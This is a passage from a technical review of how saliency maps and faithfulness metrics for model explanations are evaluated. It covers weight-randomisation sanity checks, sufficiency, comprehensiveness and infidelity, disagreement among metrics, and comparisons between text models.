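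Unlike in images, the input's pattern did not persist in text. Once the first layer was random, the highlighted words looked arbitrary even with the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues point out that an embedding has no visible shape as a picture does, and that they summed the credits of its numbers to get one credit per word. Positive and negative credits can then cancel. For example, if a word differs from the baseline by 1 in each of two numbers, average gradients of 2 and 1 give it a credit of 3, while scrambled gradients of 1.5 and −1.5 give it 0.

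They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to scrambling on text than on images. The table gives only limited support for this, because the contrast comes from comparing structural similarity on images with cosine similarity on text. Rank correlation, the only measure they report for both, is near zero in all four cases. The networks and the unit of credit also differed between images and text, and the averages covered only ten examples. The evidence better supports the narrower point that the multiplier can leave a recognisable picture in an image map.

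They advise comparing maps with and without the multiplier. Without it, though, the credits no longer add up to the change in the network's output.

### Measures that reward noise

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. For two patches A and B, structural similarity is based on the product

(2μAμB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1) × (2σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2),

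where μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σAB the covariance of the two patches, and C1 and C2 are small constants. If the patches are unrelated, σAB is zero and the second factor is C2 / (σA² + σB² + C2), which is tiny when the patches vary a lot. A method that outputs fresh random noise each time would therefore appear extremely sensitive to scrambling, although its maps contain no information about either network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an advantage.

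To reduce this advantage, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it. Gradient-based maps then looked much less sensitive to scrambling, while the sensitivity of guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one ImageNet network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise seems to explain only a small part of the differences.

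Their second proposal measures the entropy of each map's values instead of comparing maps pixel by pixel. Entropy is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bars of a histogram. The score is the relative rise in entropy after the whole network is randomized, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random maps generally ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but Hedström and colleagues found that Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a version of LRP sometimes ranked below random maps. The entropy score also ignores location, since moving the same values to different pixels leaves the histogram unchanged.

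Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test's scores and rankings stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On this measure of reliability, where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74.

Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness on maps with no negative values. The maps (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) rank their pixels in opposite orders but have a cosine of 0.995. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows the effect in a small transformer for medical images that produces its own maps. After complete scrambling, the cosine was still 0.963, so the maps would fail the check on that measure. But the overlap between the top 10% of patches had fallen to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

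### What the lower layers keep

Scrambling from the output down also leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot use it, whatever their weights. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should assign such a pixel no relevance before or after scrambling, so the two maps should be somewhat similar. In one of their examples, the smooth surface of a lake stayed irrelevant after they randomised every layer above the twelfth.

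Strong activations also tend to keep their influence, so the regions where they occur can continue to dominate the map. Binder and colleagues calculate how likely a group of weakly active neurons is to match the contribution of a strongly active group when the weights above them are random. By their formula, if the groups are the same size and one is ten times as active, the weak group matches a positive contribution from the strong one only about 3% of the time.

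Skip connections can also carry activations past a scrambled layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP maps barely changed, which was appropriate because the network still behaved much as before.

They also compared the scrambling test with a deletion test that used a blurred fill. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP looked worse than gradients and IG in the scrambling test, but clearly better in the deletion test. The deletion test is imperfect, but it is at least run on the trained network that people want explained.

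Scrambling the entire network avoids the problem with the lower layers. *GeoXplain* (2026) did this for Aurora, a weather forecasting model. The maps grew less similar to the originals as more of the model became random, and for every method they collapsed completely once the scrambling included the layers nearest the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of an image network and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps before and after for its method, SplitLRP. This suggests that those three layers hardly affect the maps, but it does not show that the maps are independent of the rest of the network.

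### When an unchanged map is correct

Completely scrambling a network can leave the correct saliency map unchanged. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing except a digit. A random network may respond to the digit simply because the rest of the image is blank, so the maps of the trained and random networks can both correctly highlight the digit.

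They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and separate networks learned to identify the digit and the shape. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one.

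The evidence consists of example maps, and guided backpropagation still fails on ordinary photographs. But the maps show that it can respond to training, so the 2018 result does not justify rejecting it for every task. Yona and Greenfeld add that a test both methods pass may be too weak to choose between them.

### What passing leaves open

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to establish whether scrambling has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. This still requires deciding how much change is enough to pass. Hedström and colleagues concluded that all the methods they tested passed, including guided backpropagation, because every method's output changed to some degree.

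If a map stays the same when every weight is randomized, that is strong evidence against the method, provided the task should lead the trained network to rely on different parts of the input than the random one does. Such a map can't show what the network has learned, because it would look the same if the network had learned nothing.

A changed map is much weaker evidence in a method's favour. Sarpong and Commey describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a program flips perfectly faithful maps from left to right. Scrambling the network changes the flipped maps exactly as much as the correct ones, so they get the same rank correlation and cosine similarity. But if the network relied on a watermark on the left, the flipped map would mark the right side as important.

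IG on BERT is a less artificial case. Its word scores changed when Kokhlikyan and colleagues scrambled the network, but when Bastings and colleagues planted tokens in the same film reviews, IG did not rank many of them at the top.

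## Why measures of faithfulness rank explanations differently

Two measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, even when the model, input and fill stay fixed. One reason is that their formulas test different things.

### Three criteria on the two-feature model

Let s(x) be the model's score for the class it predicts on the input x. Yeh and colleagues proposed a criterion for attributions in 2019, and DeYoung and colleagues proposed two more in 2020 for explanations that select a set R of words.

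- **Sufficiency** is the drop in the score when only the selected features remain: s(x) − s(x with only R). Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop after removing the selected features: s(x) − s(x without R). Higher is better.
- **Infidelity** treats the attributions as predictions. A perturbation I lists how much to subtract from each feature. The credits a predict that the score will fall by a · I, the sum of each credit times the amount subtracted from its feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, E[(a · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]. Lower is better.

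For the model min(1, x1 + x2) at the input (1, 1), with removed features filled with 0, the sets {x1} and {x1, x2} both have the ideal sufficiency of 0, because x1 alone keeps the output at 1. Removing only x1 also leaves the output at 1, because x2 remains, so {x1} has a comprehensiveness of 0. Removing both features lowers the output to 0, so {x1, x2} has a comprehensiveness of 1.

For infidelity, suppose the perturbations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally likely. The first removes x1 and the second removes x2, and neither changes the output. The third removes both, and the output falls by 1.

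| Credits | Predicted falls | Squared errors | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/6 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 1/9, 1/9, 1/9 | 1/9 |

The credits in the last row are the best possible for these perturbations. Sarpong and Commey explain that a least-squares fit gives the best credits for any distribution of perturbations. Here the best credits add up to only 2/3, so they violate the completeness axiom, which integrated gradients satisfies. The best credits also depend on the perturbations. If each perturbation removes a single feature, (0, 0) is perfect, but if every perturbation removes both, any credits that add up to 1 are perfect, including (1, 0).

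Someone who wants a sparse explanation would choose {x1} or the credits (1, 0), but comprehensiveness and infidelity both penalize that choice because it leaves out the redundant feature. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, however, set no limit on size, and in this model selecting the whole input gives the best possible value on both. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also averaged each criterion over sets of fixed sizes, from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens. *F-Fidelity*, a 2024 paper on a metric of that name, shows that if the explanation method is faithful, the size of the correct explanation can be inferred from the metric's scores.

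### One model, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues built a model for which a different explanation ranks first under each of the three criteria. The model has four features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removed features are set to 0. Infidelity is computed by removing one feature at a time, and the other two criteria use the two features with the most credit.

| Credits of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
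|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, so the credits in the first row predict these changes perfectly. But features 1 and 2 score only 1 on their own, the worst sufficiency of the three pairs. Features 2 and 3 have the best sufficiency, with a score of 7 on their own. Features 3 and 4 score 6 on their own, but they have the best comprehensiveness because removing them leaves a score of only 1.

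Any two of the criteria therefore rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so these reversals don't depend on erratic model behavior. The example proves that such reversals can happen, but its designers chose the scores to produce them, so it doesn't show how often they occur in trained networks.

### Three choices in every criterion

Shanklin and colleagues break each of eight criteria down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response, and how to combine the results. The table covers six of the eight.

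| Criterion | Altered inputs | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | perturbations from a chosen distribution | the score changes by the predicted amount | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced, all of one size | the score falls more when the replaced features have more credit | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | selected features removed | the score falls | one comparison |
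| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | top-ranked features replaced, more at each step | the score falls | average over steps |
| Sufficiency | only selected features kept | the score stays high or rises | one comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | noise added outside the top-ranked features | the score does not move either way | average over set sizes |

Whether a measure uses the sign of a change in score or only its size can reverse a ranking. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 0.70 for "positive". One set of words scores 0.70 on its own, and another scores 0.90 because the rest of the review lowered the score. Sufficiency is 0 for the first set and −0.20 for the second, and lower is better, so the second set ranks higher. A measure that used only the size of the change, as PGU does, would rank the first set higher.

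*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) examined passages in real texts that people had marked as the reasons for a label. The sufficiency of these passages partly reflected interference from the words outside them, and it appeared unrelated to how well models could learn to identify the marked words.

Rankings also depend on how a measure combines the results from different perturbations. For the three perturbations of the two-feature model, the credits (1/2, 1/2) and (5, 5) both have a correlation of 1 with the actual changes, but their infidelities are 1/6 and about 44. Correlation measures only whether the credits vary linearly with the changes, while infidelity also depends on their size.

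### The case for an incomplete requirement

From this analysis, Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a shared requirement that leaves part of its own meaning open. The argument has four steps:

1. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and people can judge accuracy only against a definite claim.
2. An explanation does not come with one definite claim. Someone who highlights "superb" may mean that the prediction depends on the word, or that the word is enough for the prediction. Someone who publishes credits may mean to predict changes in the score, to rank the features, or just to pick out the top few.
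3. The general requirement, that an explanation accurately reflect the model's behaviour, does not say which of these claims to test.
4. Several tests can therefore be legitimate, and the purpose of the explanation has to decide between them.

Shanklin and colleagues consider two other reasons the criteria might disagree. First, researchers might define faithfulness differently, with some requiring a match with the model's internal computation and others only an effect on its output. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight criteria use the same standard, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. Second, the criteria might be imperfect measures of one agreed quantity. They reply that each formula defines a different quantity, so measurement error alone does not explain the differences.

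Neither reply is conclusive. The standard is shared partly because their rules admit only criteria based on those scores, which excludes retraining tests such as ROAR. And defining a quantity exactly doesn't show that it is a reasonable version of faithfulness, since any formula defines some quantity exactly, even one that counts the vowels in the highlighted words.

The second step of the argument is stronger, and the two-feature model supports it, since x1 is sufficient for the output but not necessary. Someone who highlights x1 could be claiming that it is sufficient or that it is necessary, and more accurate measurement would not show which they meant.

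#### Reasons for refusing a loan

In some settings, the purpose narrows the choice. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal letter. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors, then selects the factors with the largest shares.

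The reference profile acts as the baseline. The bank's illustration used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. An example in the official guidance instead compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near that threshold, because applicants should learn from the letter where they fell short of approval.

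Knowing an explanation's purpose helps less when factors act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each of the first two factors 2, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use was wrong, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor, but the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

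Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one would solve this case. But when two factors can each trigger the same penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would get credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave this choice open.

### Fourteen metrics and three dummy maps

Some criteria may also be poor measures. One way to check is to test them on explanations that should rank poorly. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, applied 14 metrics to nine saliency methods and three dummy explanations: random noise, an edge detector and a bright spot at the centre of every image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one.

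The metrics' rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of methods in the same order and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. A value of 0.9 means that the two rankings agree on 95% of the pairs.

Metrics of other properties often agreed. Two measures of a map's complexity correlated at 0.94 to 1.00, and two measures of its stability under small changes to the image correlated at 0.88 to 1.00. But no pair of the six faithfulness metrics correlated significantly in all three settings. Faithfulness correlation and the related faithfulness estimate came closest, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 on the two ImageNet networks. Faithfulness estimate correlates each feature's credit with the effect of removing it.

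The fill changed how the metrics correlated with each other. One monotonicity metric measures whether the score keeps rising as features return in order of increasing importance. Its correlation with pixel flipping, a form of deletion test, was −0.67 when the fill was white and −0.01 when the fill was a single value drawn from the image's own range.

The fill also changed each metric's own ranking of the methods. For pixel flipping and the monotonicity metric, the correlation between rankings under two fills was sometimes below 0.2. Selectivity, which removes patches instead of single pixels, was the only metric for which this correlation stayed above 0.85 for every pair of fills.

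No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies low. Pixel flipping and selectivity gave random noise a good rank on ResNet-50, so selectivity was unreliable even though it was stable under different fills. The central spot ranked first or last on the monotonicity metric, depending on the dataset.

A high ranking for the spot is less troubling than one for random noise. The spot ignores the network, but it often covers the main object and so may mark pixels that do affect the score. If a metric ranks random noise above real methods, either the metric is measuring something other than importance, such as the damage done by scattered pixels, or those methods rank pixels very badly.

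Later work found similar failures. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tested a measure that, like the LSC score, crops an image to the rectangle around the top-ranked pixels. The measure clearly separated a random map from real methods only on a vision transformer. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a plainly wrong map that can score higher than leading methods on existing metrics.

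### Telling noise from a different question

A metric can also fail because its average score barely varies between methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) ran faithfulness correlation on convolutional networks and vision transformers with a standard setting of 20 runs. The average score for every combination of method and network lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test gave no evidence that the methods differed. Scores for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.22 to 0.25. If each score is a correlation over 20 random removals, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.23. The metric therefore seems to have measured mostly noise at this setting, and more removals per image might give a different result.

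The largest recent comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), found more agreement among metrics. It applied 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods for document-reading models, some of which use the text, its layout and the page image together. Sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate, AOPC and a close relative of AOPC had strong rank correlations with one another.

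The set-up probably helped, because Saifullah and colleagues added up every method's credits over the same words and image patches, which removed the contrast between speckled and smooth maps. The five metrics also used the same fills. The researchers chose these by replacing random features and picking the fill that lowered the model's performance least, reasoning that a larger drop probably came from unfamiliar inputs. This rule does not guarantee a good fill, since a small drop can also mean that the fill left information in place.

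The method that ranks best on several metrics with the same fill also isn't necessarily the most faithful. Occlusion ranked best overall, but it may have had an advantage because it measures importance by replacing features with the same fill that the tests used.

Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the other faithfulness metrics in the document study, probably because they were measured poorly. Infidelity, computed with added noise, gave nearly identical scores to every method except two based on attention. Monotonicity was a yes-or-no test that almost every explanation failed, because even the smallest dip in the curve counted as a failure. Stassin and colleagues had found the same problem three years earlier and replaced the yes-or-no result with a percentage.

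A comparison of metrics means little without their settings. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes turning an explanation into a small predictor and testing it on new data. The resulting ranking of four methods had an average correlation of 0.452 with the ranking from faithfulness correlation, when the latter used 50 random subsets, each covering 30% of the features, and replaced those features with their training averages.

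Faithfulness metrics can be tested more directly when the correct answer is known. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested infidelity and three other metrics on a transparent model whose correct explanations the researchers could work out. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the study found some metrics too unreliable for real use. *F-Fidelity* compares metrics on explanation methods whose correct ranking is known in advance, using images, time series and text. Its own metric recovered that ranking better than existing ones.

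These results show that measurement errors are common and cause some of the disagreement, but an incomplete requirement also contributes. In the four-feature model, the scores are exact and involve no sampling, yet three different explanations rank first under different criteria. Repeating a test with more random draws helps separate the two causes, since disagreement due to sampling should shrink while disagreement about what to test should remain. It doesn't help with errors caused by unfamiliar inputs, because a network can respond to a bad fill in the same misleading way every time.

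### Comparing one text model with another

Researchers have also used faithfulness scores to compare models, assuming that a model with higher scores is easier to interpret. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) tested this practice on BERT and RoBERTa. They ranked the words in each text with integrated gradients and masked them one by one, most important first, until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average share of words masked by that point. A text whose class never changes counts as fully masked and scores 0.

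| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Classification performance (macro F1) | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4% | 11.8% |
| Texts whose class never changed | 9% | 86% |

The two models classify comments almost equally well, yet BERT's fidelity is more than twice as high as RoBERTa's. The last row explains the gap. Only 14% of texts changed class for RoBERTa, so those texts must have an average fidelity of about 84% to produce the overall 11.8%. This means they changed class after losing about 16% of their words. By the same calculation, BERT's texts changed class only after losing about 67%. RoBERTa therefore has the higher fidelity among the texts that changed class.

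The models probably make different predictions for a text with nearly all its words removed. About 91% of the comments are harmless. If RoBERTa classifies a nearly empty text as harmless, those comments will never change class, while toxic ones will change as soon as they lose the offensive words. BERT may classify such a text as toxic, which would explain why 91% of its predictions changed. Neither tendency is strong evidence about the quality of the explanations.

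Crothers and colleagues point out that RoBERTa's low score may be a strength, since deleting words from a harmless comment should rarely make it toxic. They also found that masked texts produced internal representations unlike those of ordinary texts, and that masking two words was enough to cause this in short film reviews.

The predicted probability can even rise again as masking continues. In the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking the three most important words lowered the probability of "positive" from 99% to 72%, but masking two more raised it to 95%. The explanation would therefore score better on a test that stopped after three words than on one that stopped after five, and another model's probability might start rising at a different point. For this reason, Crothers and colleagues advise against using these faithfulness scores to compare models, but still consider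 them useful for comparing explanations of a single model.
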